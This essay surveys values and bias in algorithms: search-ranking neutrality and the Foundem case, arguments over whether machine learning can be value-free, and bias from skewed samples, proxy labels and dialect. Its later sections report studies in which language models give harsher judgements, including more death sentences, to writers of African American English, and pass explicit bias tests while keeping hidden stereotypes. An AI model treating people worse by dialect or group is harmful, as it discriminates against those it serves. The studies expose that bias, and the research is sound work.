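Suppose someone searches for "hurricane" and a search engine has two pages to rank. The first is long and detailed, and covers how hurricanes form, the unremarkable Hurricane Hortense, and forest fires. The second is short, and covers Hurricane Katrina and tornadoes. Phillips-Brown names four dimensions on which the pages might differ. Aboutness is how directly a page concerns the search term. Salience is how prominent its subject is, so Katrina ranks above Hortense. Similarity is how much its subject resembles the search term, so tornadoes rank above forest fires. Informativeness is how much the page says about its subjects. The paper gives no scores, but some invented ones show how the ranking depends on the weight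 given to each dimension.

| Dimension | Detailed page | Short page |
|---|---|---|
| Aboutness | 8 | 6 |
| Salience | 2 | 9 |
| Similarity | 3 | 7 |
| Informativeness | 9 | 3 |

With equal weights, the short page wins by 6.25 to 5.5. If informativeness gets a weight of 0.4 and the other three get 0.2 each, the detailed page wins by 6.2 to 5.6. Equal weights are not clearly neutral, because the result depends on how someone has divided up relevance. An engineer might reasonably treat salience and similarity as a single dimension, familiarity, and average them. The detailed page would then score 8, 2.5 and 9, and the short one 6, 8 and 3. With equal weights on these three, the detailed page would win by 6.5 to about 5.7.

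Some philosophers deny that having several dimensions makes things incomparable. If they are right, there is always a fact about which page is more relevant, and engineers could be trying to discover the correct weights. A bad ranking would be a mistake rather than a sign that some other value had influenced it. Phillips-Brown relies on the more common view, and needs only the claim that incomparability sometimes arises.

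Another objection is that the weights may never have been up to the engineer, because the searcher's purpose always fixes them. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton supposedly replied, "Well, that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but Sutton explained why he chose banks over other targets. If both typed the question into a search engine, different pages would be relevant to each.

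Phillips-Brown accepts that some purposes determine the weights, but not that all do. A child who is curious about hurricanes may have no particular fact or aspect in mind, so the child's purpose does not determine whether salience should get more weight than detail. This seems right, and such searches must be common. A company could predict which page the child would click on or spend longest reading, but it would then have to decide whether to count clicks, reading time or both, and how much weight to give each, as Twitter did when it gave replies far more weight than likes.

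A search engine could choose at random, but no lottery is neutral in every way. Phillips-Brown gives the example of a newspaper that can interview only one of six presidential candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it draws a name from a hat, a Republican gets the interview two times out of three. If it first tosses a coin to choose the party, each Democrat has a one in four chance and each Republican has one in eight. The newspaper can be neutral between candidates or between parties, but not both. It is less clear that choosing a lottery always involves a value, since an engineer might randomise over individual pages out of habit, without wanting to help anyone. The argument therefore gives stronger support to the claim that relevance cannot settle every ranking than to the claim that some other value must settle the rest.

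### Beyond search

The same reasoning applies to any system whose aim leaves some of its results open. Being qualified for a job also has several dimensions, and the aim of finding good salespeople doesn't settle how much closing sales matters compared with impressing a manager. The algorithm fitted the weights in the firm's model to data without an engineer picking them, but the firm first had to choose a label, and it chose review scores. The model gave 79 to an applicant with a grade average of 3.5 and an interview score of 6, and 82 to one with 3.0 and 8. If the firm had trained it on sales instead, the formula might have been 20 + (12 × grade average) + (2 × interview score), and the first applicant would then have scored 74 and the second 72.

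Phillips-Brown describes other ways an aim can fail to settle how an algorithm should work. Suppose a child-welfare agency wants software to sort foster children into low, medium and high risk of abuse if they return to their families. That aim doesn't specify whether high risk starts at 10, 20 or 50 per cent. An algorithm for pre-trial detention may have to combine the risk that a defendant will commit a crime with the risk that the defendant will miss a court date. If one defendant is slightly more likely to commit a crime and another slightly more likely to miss court, the aims of preventing crime and ensuring attendance conflict, and someone has to decide how much each should count.

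### Foundem and avoidable bias

Complaints about biased search engines can have a point even if no search engine is neutral, because an unbiased judgement of relevance sometimes exists. For the query "LeBron James", pages about the basketball player are more relevant than Phillips-Brown's professional website, however anyone weights the dimensions of relevance. The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie seemed to doubt that such complaints make sense when he argued in 2014 that accusing a search algorithm of bias implies that an unbiased judgement of relevance exists.

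This leads Phillips-Brown to distinguish two ways in which external values can bias a ranking. A search engine has overriding bias if an external value leads it to rank a less relevant page above a more relevant one. It has supplementing bias if an external value decides the order of pages that are incomparable in relevance. Overriding bias is always avoidable, but if the impossibility argument works, supplementing bias is inevitable, and people can sensibly complain only about which values decide the order.

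Google's treatment of Foundem, a British price-comparison site, illustrates avoidable bias. Adam and Shivaun Raff started the site in 2005. On 26 June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm, and Foundem fell from the top three results to the seventies, where hardly anyone would see it. It never recovered from the loss of traffic. The Raffs campaigned for "search neutrality" and became the first complainants in an EU case against Google. In 2017 the EU fined Google €2.42 billion after finding that its search engine had unfairly favoured Google's own shopping service over competitors, including Foundem.

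Foundem stayed near the top of Yahoo's and Microsoft's results, which suggests that the site had not become worse. This evidence is indirect, since those companies may have weighted relevance differently from Google in good faith. The EU's case was more direct. As Phillips-Brown describes it, the EU alleged that Google ranked its own pages above competitors' pages for financial gain, even when its own were less relevant. The impossibility of perfect neutrality would not have excused this, because Google could have left the more relevant pages on top.

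Overriding relevance is sometimes justified. A search engine should refuse to return child sexual abuse images, even though this overrides relevance for the people looking for them. Phillips-Brown also suggests that a search company could fairly promote its own products if it had forty rivals and told its users what it was doing, because they could easily switch. He calls neutrality "a false ideal and a faulty shield" because what matters is which values affect the results and how.

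Companies and campaigners can still ask for what Phillips-Brown calls local neutrality, which is more limited. It rules out only one kind of value, such as the operator's financial interests, and a search engine can achieve it. But it would not have resolved every complaint that a business like Foundem could make. Small companies are usually less salient than large ones, so a search engine that gives salience a lot of weight will rank them lower even if its operator gains nothing by it. A small company has no grounds for complaint if its page is less relevant on any weighting, but it does if it loses only because of the weight on salience, since the operator could just as well have chosen a different weight.

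## Whether learning from data can be free of values

A search engine's aim does not determine every ranking, but other programs have more definite aims. If software predicts which tumours are malignant, later tests will usually show whether it was right. It might seem that such a program could be value-free, shaped only by considerations that bear on truth.

Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), argues that this is impossible. She puts aside two easy reasons for agreeing with her, namely that data about people record past injustices and that engineers have to make money for their employers. Her question is whether even a superhuman engineer, free of all such pressures, could build a value-free learning algorithm for use in the real world. In outline, her argument is:

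1. Data never settle which generalisation is correct, because more than one always fits them.
2. A learner must therefore rely on assumptions that go beyond the data.
3. To keep values out, the engineer would have to choose these assumptions using only virtues that seem to concern truth, such as simplicity and consistency with accepted theories.
4. Nobody can cleanly separate these virtues from social and political values.
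5. So no learning algorithm can be value-free, even in principle.

### Why data are never enough

Philosophers call the first premise the underdetermination of theory by evidence. Suppose three past hires had interview scores of 4, 6 and 8, and later received review scores of 60, 70 and 80. A straight line through these points predicts a review score of 90 for an applicant who scores 10 in the interview. Another rule, on which review scores stop rising once the interview score reaches 8, predicts 80. Both rules fit the files perfectly, but the applicant would pass a cutoff of 85 only under the first. More files might rule out one of these rules, but other rules would still fit, as in the number puzzle that illustrated inductive bias.

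The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume asked why past cases should support any conclusion at all about new ones. We can't answer that relying on the past has worked so far, because that answer already relies on the past. Assuming that the future will be like the past also does little to help us choose between the two rules in the hiring example, since both continue a pattern from the files.

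The no-free-lunch theorem is a related mathematical result. According to its best-known version, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on unseen cases if every possible pattern of outcomes counts equally. Suppose an algorithm must predict whether each of two new applicants will succeed. There are four possible outcomes: both succeed, both fail, only the first succeeds, or only the second succeeds. An algorithm that predicts two successes gets 2, 0, 1 and 1 predictions right in these cases, an average of 1. One that predicts success for only the first applicant gets 1, 1, 2 and 0 right, also an average of 1. The old files make no difference, because all four outcomes are consistent with them.

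Algorithms can still differ in how well they work in practice. Tom Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025) that counting every pattern equally amounts to assuming a completely random world, in which nobody could learn anything. A more modest version of the theorem, which doesn't need this assumption, states that for any learning algorithm there is some possible situation in which it will probably do badly. This is enough to show that no algorithm works everywhere and that every learner needs assumptions, which are the first two steps of Johnson's argument.

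The theorem does not show that the assumptions have to be moral or political, but in 2021 the philosopher Ravit Dotan used it to argue that they probably do. She reasoned that if accuracy can't choose between hypotheses without further assumptions, it can't justify relying on other scientific virtues either, and social values are natural candidates for guiding the choice. Sterkenburg thinks this is too quick, because an engineer can also choose using beliefs about the subject, which may be false but need not be moral or political. For example, someone who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic crystal form can examine a single sample of a salt and draw a conclusion about all of it.

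### Whether simplicity is a social value

Johnson's fourth premise, called the demarcation argument, is that no one can draw a clear line between values that concern truth and values that don't. In 1977 the historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness as grounds for choosing between theories. The philosopher Helen Longino later compared virtues like these with others she drew from feminist work on science, including novelty, usefulness for human needs, and a willingness to recognise many different kinds of thing. Johnson finds two arguments in Longino's comparison.

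The *justification* version concerns the choice between virtues. Kuhn's list includes consistency with what scientists already accept, while Longino's includes novelty, meaning departure from it. If the accepted theories in a field have ignored women, people content with that will want consistency and people who object will want novelty. The reason for preferring either virtue is partly political, so the preference is value-laden. An engineer faces a similar choice between a simple model with few adjustable numbers and a flexible one that can treat different kinds of people differently. Defending the simple model by appealing to simplicity would assume what needs defending, so the engineer will probably mention what the program is for and who will use it.

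The *constitutive* version concerns what a virtue amounts to in a particular society. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the sleeping drug Ambien. The clinical trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between men and women, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose. Many women who took the drug at night still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Assuming one kind of patient is simpler than assuming two, but the kind assumed in the trials was male. Johnson argues that where men count as the standard case, a preference for simplicity favours men, even if no researcher wants it to.

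Neither version seems to establish that the virtues are *always* social. An engineer choosing between a simple and a flexible model can often test both on files kept out of training and keep the more accurate one. The Ambien dose was also a mistake by purely scientific standards, since it was wrong for about half of the people who might take it, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to correct it. The case is better evidence that social assumptions affect which simplifications people try and how long their errors go unnoticed. Johnson's stronger example is the loss function. Engineers want it to match the real harm errors do, and what counts as harm depends on what people care about.

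### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

The argument from *inductive risk* doesn't depend on whether simplicity is political. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), started from the premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job. No hypothesis is ever completely certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

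Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000. Ratti and Russo explain in *Science and Values* (2024) that she extended it from accepting hypotheses to earlier decisions, such as which methods to use and how to describe and interpret data. One of her examples is a study of whether an air pollutant is toxic. A false alarm would cause needless worry and regulation, while a missed danger would harm people's health. The standard of evidence therefore depends on how the harms from these two errors compare.

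The comparison can be made exact. Let *p* be the probability that the pollutant is toxic, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

expected cost of acting = (1 − *p*) × *F*

expected cost of not acting = *p* × *M*

Acting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *F* < *p*(*F* + *M*), so the rule is:

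act when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm carries a loss of 1 and a miss a loss of 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. If the losses are reversed, it is 4/5, or 0.8. A regulator who thinks there is an even chance that the pollutant is toxic should therefore act in the first case and wait in the second. Only the ratio matters, so losses of 10 and 40 also give 0.2. The hiring firm's threshold of 0.75 came from the same rule, with a loss of 3 for a bad hire and 1 for missing a good one.

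Like the firm's files, measurements of the air can change *p* but can't show how much each mistake matters. Johnson gives a similar example of software that recognises human shapes. Accuracy of 75 per cent might be tolerable if the software switches on office lights, but its accuracy should be close to perfect in a self-driving car.

### Whether to report only probabilities

The formula also suggests that science could be value-free if scientists supplied *p* and let other people supply *F* and *M*. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept or reject them. He imagined a laboratory testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The same probability might be high enough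 for vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for vaccinating children, and the hypothesis does not specify who will get the vaccine. A scientific law is relevant to even more decisions, so no single threshold could suit all of them. Jeffrey did not think this was a fully satisfactory account of science, but it describes some software well, such as a hiring model that shows a recruiter a probability of 0.7 and leaves the decision to the recruiter.

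Rudner had already answered this reply by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.7 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7, and so runs the same kind of risk again. Jeffrey's defenders respond that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis. Critics reply that real scientists don't calculate their confidence like ideal reasoners, though Johnson grants that a computer might come closer.

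Rudner's answer is more convincing when applied to how somebody arrived at the probability. Suppose one reasonable model puts the probability that a pollutant is toxic at 0.18 and another puts it at 0.24. If the regulator's threshold for acting is 0.2, a developer who publishes only one of these figures has in effect decided whether the regulator acts. The developer could publish both, but a model that involves ten independent yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible versions, and nobody could use all of them. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion on related grounds, by considering the form in which scientists have to communicate their results to policy makers.

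Johnson's simplest answer is that most machine-learning programs do more than report probabilities. A self-driving car has to brake or not brake, and a spam filter has to put each message in the inbox or the spam folder. Even when a person makes the final decision, a program's score may sway it, as studies have found with judges who receive risk scores for defendants. If a program can be value-free only when it does nothing more than report probabilities, few programs in use today are value-free. Jeffrey's position is then defensible, but it covers only a small part of what such systems do.

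### What makes a choice value-laden

Some of this disagreement comes from different uses of "value-laden". *On "Value-Laden" Science* (Zina Ward, 2021) distinguishes four ways values can bear on a choice. They can cause it, be affected by it, motivate it or justify it. The difference matters, for example, when an engineer chooses squared error as the loss function for the hiring model.

The firm started the project to save money, so that value helped cause every later choice, including the choice of squared error. This is true but not very informative. The choice also affects something people value, since it can decide who gets an interview, as it did for the applicant who passed the cutoff under squared error but not under absolute error. The engineer may have chosen squared error only because it is easy to compute, but whether the choice is justified depends partly on whether one large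 error really is worse for the firm and its applicants than several small ones.

Ward thinks the argument from inductive risk makes most sense as a claim about justification. In a later handbook chapter, *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, she considers the objection that a scientist could always avoid using values by tossing a coin. If the engineer tossed a coin between the two loss functions, no moral or commercial value would have motivated the choice. But the result would still affect applicants, and the engineer would have no justification to offer them.

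Johnson's conclusion is therefore easy to accept as a claim about causes or effects, but much more controversial as a claim about reasons, which is how Sterkenburg tests it.

### Epistemic reasons and the postcode reader

Sterkenburg objects that Johnson's argument obscures engineers' *epistemic* reasons, meaning reasons to do with knowledge and truth, though he does not claim that learning algorithms are value-free. He also doubts that we must rely on values wherever we lack such reasons. If Hume was right that nothing ultimately justifies our assumptions about unseen cases, then moral values do not justify them either, since otherwise they would solve Hume's problem.

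To find the epistemic reasons, Sterkenburg separates a general learning rule from the assumptions that someone adds for a particular subject. A common rule is to choose, from a set of candidate models, the one that makes the fewest errors on the training data. Mathematicians have proved that the chosen model will very probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the set if the examples come independently from one unchanging source, the set is limited enough and there is enough data.

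The proof also provides a reason for preferring simplicity that has nothing to do with politics. In a standard version, for a finite set of *N* models, a sufficient number of examples is:

2 × ln(2*N* / *d*) / *e*²

Here *e* is how far the chosen model's error rate may exceed the best one's, and *d* is the accepted chance of failure. With both at 0.05, about 8,500 examples are enough for 1,000 models, while a million models need about 14,000. A smaller set of models therefore needs less data for the same guarantee. An engineer who keeps the set small may be doing so for the sake of accuracy.

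The guarantee compares the chosen model only with others in the set, all of which might be poor. It also assumes that the source of the data doesn't change, which is often false, for instance when a firm's old files describe a job that has since changed. Sterkenburg adds that theorists make this assumption partly because it is mathematically convenient. He also notes that some very large modern networks predict accurately even though their sets of models are far too big by the standards of the classical theory.

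His main example is a program for reading handwritten digits, which Yann LeCun and colleagues described in 1989. They trained a neural network on images of postcode digits from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Each image was a grid of 16 by 16 pixels with a label from 0 to 9. The researchers based the network's design on two facts about shapes. A feature that is useful in one part of an image, such as a short vertical stroke, is probably useful elsewhere, and a 7 is still a 7 if it moves slightly to the left. The network therefore reused the same small detectors across the whole image, a design now known as a convolutional network.

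Reusing detectors greatly reduces how many numbers the network has to learn. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels fits into 144 positions on such a grid. A detector for that patch needs 25 weights if the network uses the same ones everywhere, but 3,600 if each position has its own. LeCun and colleagues said they wanted few adjustable numbers because this made correct predictions on new images more likely. Their reasons were about digits and learning, and it is hard to find a social value in the fact that a digit can appear in different positions.

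Other decisions had weaker epistemic support. The researchers would ideally have minimised the number of misread digits, but their training method needs a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. A count of mistakes does not, so they used squared error. They also had to choose the starting weights and the functions inside the network without evidence that any one option was best. Sterkenburg concludes that computational convenience and other practical considerations inevitably affect a working algorithm. He leaves open whether these belong with the social and ethical values Johnson has in mind.

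It seems better to distinguish practical preferences from moral values, since wanting a program to finish on time is not a moral position. But a choice made for convenience can still have moral consequences, as the use of squared error did in the hiring example. Being easier to compute does little to justify that choice to a rejected applicant.

### Other stages of a project

People also made decisions about the postcode reader outside the learning algorithm. Somebody decided to automate work that people had been doing, and somebody judged that mail from Buffalo was representative enough. The network later failed on some styles of handwriting missing from its training data. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Justin Biddle (2020) examines decisions like these in software that predicts reoffending. He argues that such systems are value-laden in much the same way as human decision-making, because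 people have to make trade-offs when designing them. He names six stages that involve such trade-offs, and the hiring firm would face all of them.

| Stage | A decision for the hiring firm |
|---|---|
| Framing the problem | Whether to predict review scores or sales |
| Data | Which offices' files to use, and what the model must be able to do |
| Accuracy and explainability | Whether to accept a less accurate formula that applicants could understand |
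| Conceptions of fairness | Which statistical measure of equal treatment to satisfy, if any |
| Choice of outputs | Whether recruiters see a score or only "interview" and "reject" |
| Transparency in use | How much to tell applicants about the model |

Most of these decisions come before or after the step that Sterkenburg examines, so he can agree with Biddle about the system as a whole. He also admits that the steps overlap. Choosing a loss function is part of stating the problem, because the loss defines success, but also part of designing the algorithm, because some losses are too hard to minimise. Social considerations from one step can therefore influence the others.

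### Why "value-laden" does not mean unfair or arbitrary

In *For Values in Science* (2024), Matthew Brown reports a near consensus among philosophers who specialise in science and values that the ideal of value-free science is untenable, although defences of it still appear regularly. For machine learning, the case against the ideal is strongest where a system acts on its predictions, because nobody can justify a threshold for acting without comparing how bad the different errors would be. Johnson's broader claim, that the scientific virtues themselves cannot be separated from social values, is less secure. Sterkenburg has shown that some preferences for simplicity rest on theorems and that some assumptions rest on facts about the subject. Defenders of the ideal can still appeal to those reasons and to Jeffrey's distinction between a probability and a decision, but these do not make a hiring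 system value-free.

A learning system can depend on value judgements without being unfair. Smoke alarms, for example, are set to go off at a low threshold because a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm. That choice is a value judgement, but it wrongs nobody. A threshold may be unfair if the person who set it ignored the harm to some of the people it affects, but critics have to show this case by case.

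Value judgements are not arbitrary either. A regulator who decides that a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm has to set the threshold at 0.2, and choosing 0.6 would be a mistake by their own standards. People can also argue about how bad each error is, by asking how many residents would fall ill and how many workers would lose their jobs. Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science* that values influence research illegitimately when they drive it towards a predetermined conclusion. By this test, a factory owner who kept adjusting a model until it classified the factory's emissions as safe would be using values illegitimately, but a regulator who set a low threshold before seeing the results would not.

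Rudner thought that scientists who refuse to notice their value judgements still make them, but haphazardly, and that objectivity requires stating them precisely. Johnson argues further that people are obliged to do only what they can do, so if no algorithm can be value-free, engineers have no duty to make one. In that case, a critic cannot object to a fairness requirement just because a designer deliberately brought values into the system by adding it. The critic would have to argue that the requirement is a bad one.

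## How samples, labels and proxies bring bias into a model

A firm can choose a sensible goal and weigh its errors carefully but still build a model that underrates some group of people, often because of problems in the training data. The examples may include too few people from some group, or the label may measure something other than what the firm wants to know. An input that seems unrelated to a protected trait may also be a proxy, meaning that it carries information about that trait. These faults can occur together, but they need different repairs.

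### Too few faces of some kinds

The best-known evidence about unrepresentative samples comes from software that analyses faces. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Two standard collections of test faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. The programs' error rates reached 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, which made one of the programs, soon greatly improved its results for Black women by balancing its data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

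Face recognition proper is the separate task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Training adjusts a network to give two pictures of the same person a high similarity score and pictures of different people a low one. The system later declares a match when a score passes a threshold. If the training set has few faces from some group, the network may not learn the features that tell members of that group apart. Photographs of two different people from the group can then score above a threshold that works well for everyone else.

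The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of these algorithms on photographs that it keeps private. For each algorithm it sets one threshold, at which about 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people wrongly match. In the March 2025 results, the Federation of American Scientists found that the most accurate algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about one in 50 among West African women over 65. Across the ten best algorithms, the rate of wrong matches was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Missed matches varied much less between groups.

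The exact ratios are uncertain because small groups give noisy estimates and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the gap between racial groups is about 1.5-fold in practice. But NIST has found gaps in the same direction since 2019. In *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) gives similar figures for a different algorithm, from 2023. It wrongly matched 1 pair in 72 among Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35.

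False matches matter most when the police or a shop compare one face with a whole gallery of stored photographs. Grother works through an example with 20,000 people from one group in the gallery and 80,000 from another. Suppose the false match rate is 1 in 100,000 within the first group and 1 in 10 million within the second, and nobody matches across groups. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery, the expected numbers of false matches are:

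first group: 1,000 × 20,000 ÷ 100,000 = 200

second group: 1,000 × 80,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 8

Doubling the first group's numbers in the gallery to 40,000 would raise its false matches to 400. A group can therefore face more false matches both because it is scarce in the training data and because it is common in the gallery, as Black people may be in a collection of American mugshots.

More representative training data can repair part of this. The Federation cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian ones, and Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms now have low false match rates on Chinese faces. But balanced data doesn't guarantee equal accuracy. One research dataset had as many Asian and Indian faces as white and African ones, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the pictures. Some experiments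 with balanced data still found unequal accuracy, and a few found smaller gaps with less balanced data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to people looking alike, with under-representation in training as one possible cause of the differences between groups. Missed matches often have a simpler explanation, such as poor lighting of dark skin or a camera at the wrong height for a very tall person, which new training data would not correct.

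### Predicting cost instead of need

A model trained on a representative sample can still be biased if its label is wrong. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), a study of a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the program's label was the cost of each patient's care in the coming year.

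Spending and need are related, since sick people generally cost more. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. The model learned this pattern accurately. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the score was close to unbiased as a prediction of spending, but it badly understated Black patients' need relative to that of white patients.

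The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for consideration. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

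A larger sample would only have produced a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. The researchers instead trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the program's manufacturer on a label that combined health and cost. In national data on about 3.7 million patients, the excess illness among Black patients compared with white patients with the same scores was 84 per cent lower under this label.

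This is unusually good evidence for changing a label, because the inputs and the patients stayed the same. The new label is still flawed, because the records include only illnesses a doctor has diagnosed, so people who rarely see a doctor will look healthier than they are. The hiring firm has a harder problem, since it may have no other data that is much closer to what it means by a good employee.

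### Why deleting a protected trait fails

The health program did not use race as an input, so its makers could truthfully have called it blind to race. An invented example shows why that offers so little protection. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, all equally qualified. Past managers accepted 60 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B. The applicants come from two districts:

| District | Group A | Group B | Past acceptance rate |
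|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 applied, 48 accepted | 20 applied, 6 accepted | 54% |
| Y | 20 applied, 12 accepted | 80 applied, 24 accepted | 36% |

An engineer deletes the group column and trains a model on district alone, with past acceptance as the label. The model gives everyone in X a score of 54 per cent and everyone in Y a score of 36 per cent. With a threshold of 50 per cent, it accepts all of X and none of Y, which means 80 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B. The gap between the groups is now 60 percentage points, twice what it was under the managers, which shows that a threshold can widen a gap in past decisions as well as reproduce it.

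The district predicts acceptance here only because the label is biased. If the managers had accepted 45 per cent of each group, the acceptance rate would have been 45 per cent in both districts, and the address would not have helped a model predict acceptance. Deleting the district as well would solve the problem in this example, but real files contain many partial clues, such as schools, hobbies and gaps in employment. Suppose the groups are of equal size and a single clue points to the right group 80 per cent of the time. The odds that it is right are 4 to 1. If three independent clues of this strength agree, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, a probability of about 98 per cent. Removing every such clue might leave little information for judging anyone's qualifications.

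Keeping the protected trait in the data lets the firm see the managers' acceptance rates of 60 and 30 per cent for the two groups and correct for the difference. If it has good reason to think that the groups were equally qualified, it can treat 30 of the 70 rejected members of B as if the managers had accepted them. That adds 6 acceptances in X and 24 in Y, which brings both districts to a rate of 60 per cent, so the model would have to use something other than address to choose between people. The hard part for a real firm would be defending the assumption of equal qualification, which this example takes for granted.

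A protected trait can also help a model correct for an input that means different things for different groups. In the earlier example, women's predicted reviews were 4 points too low because interviewers marked them below equally able men. If the reviews were fair, a model given each applicant's sex could learn to add those points back, while a model without it would still underrate women. But adding the points when scoring real applicants might be unlawful, because it treats people differently by sex. A firm can still use the trait to test its model and correct its training data.

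### Dialect and accent as proxies

A language model takes a whole text as input, so there is no column to delete, and the wording alone may suggest where the writer comes from. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested the effects of this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024). They adapted the matched guise technique, used by sociolinguists since the 1960s, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. They gave language models tweets in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writers were like. "She be working late" in African American English means roughly the same as "She usually works late" in Standard American English.

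Although the prompts didn't mention race, the models associated African American English with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary murder trial in which the defendant's only statement was a tweet, they chose a death sentence 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for Standard American English. When the researchers asked explicitly about Black people, the models' descriptions were much more favourable. Some tests used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, so differences in their results are hard to attribute to anything except dialect. Others used unmatched tweets, whose subject matter could also have affected the judgements.

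Comparing these two dialects can't show whether a model reacts to the writer's apparent race or to the dialect's low prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment that Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji designed to separate the two. They added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which differ in prestige but suggest the same nationality, and wrote 260 groups of sentences, each saying the same thing in all four varieties. They had ten models with publicly available weights judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and measured how strongly the models connected each variety with words such as "trustworthy" or "shady". From more than half a million scores, they found that models can attach different stereotypes to different dialects. The experiment doesn't show how often a landlord's software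 would reject someone because of these stereotypes.

The problem extends beyond race and English. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found that models have negative associations with regional dialects, which more than 40 per cent of Germans speak. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing them text in it, in contrast to Hofmann's results for race. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to be careful about race but have given little thought to speakers of German dialects.

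Models that take speech input could react to accents in the same way, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), a model from the Voxtral family answered between 78.75 and 80.5 per cent of questions correctly whether the voice was American, British or Indian. Reversing the order of the answer options made more difference than the accent, up to 5.25 percentage points for the same voice. Accent had a larger effect when there was no single right answer. *VIBE* (2026) compared how models responded to open-ended tasks using recordings of 24 speakers with different first languages, and found that accent affected advice about four times as much as it affected reviews of candidates.

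*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) reports that answers to people with Eastern European accents won 31.6 per cent of head-to-head comparisons and lost to every other accent. In most cases the models were equally polite to everyone, so the difference lay in how helpful their advice was. But when an AI judge picked the worst answer in each of 238 groups, it chose the one given to an Eastern European accent 52 times. An even split among the six accents would be about 40, and the difference was not statistically significant. Accent bias in these systems seems real in some tasks, but smaller and less consistent than dialect bias in written text.

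### Models that pass the obvious tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found Hofmann's contrast between open and hidden prejudice in a broader set of experiments, reported in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They began with standard bias tests, which GPT-4 passed almost perfectly. When a question didn't contain enough information to say which of two people had done something bad, GPT-4 declined to guess 98 per cent of the time. They then gave eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, indirect tests of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

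In the first test, the model receives a list of words and must write one of two group labels beside each. The score is the share of the first group's words that fit its stereotype, plus the same share for the second group, minus 1. It is 1 if every word follows the stereotype and 0 if the words are evenly mixed. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences, so its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. When the labels were "black" and "white", it put all eight pleasant words beside "white" and all eight unpleasant ones beside "black". On average, the models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes.

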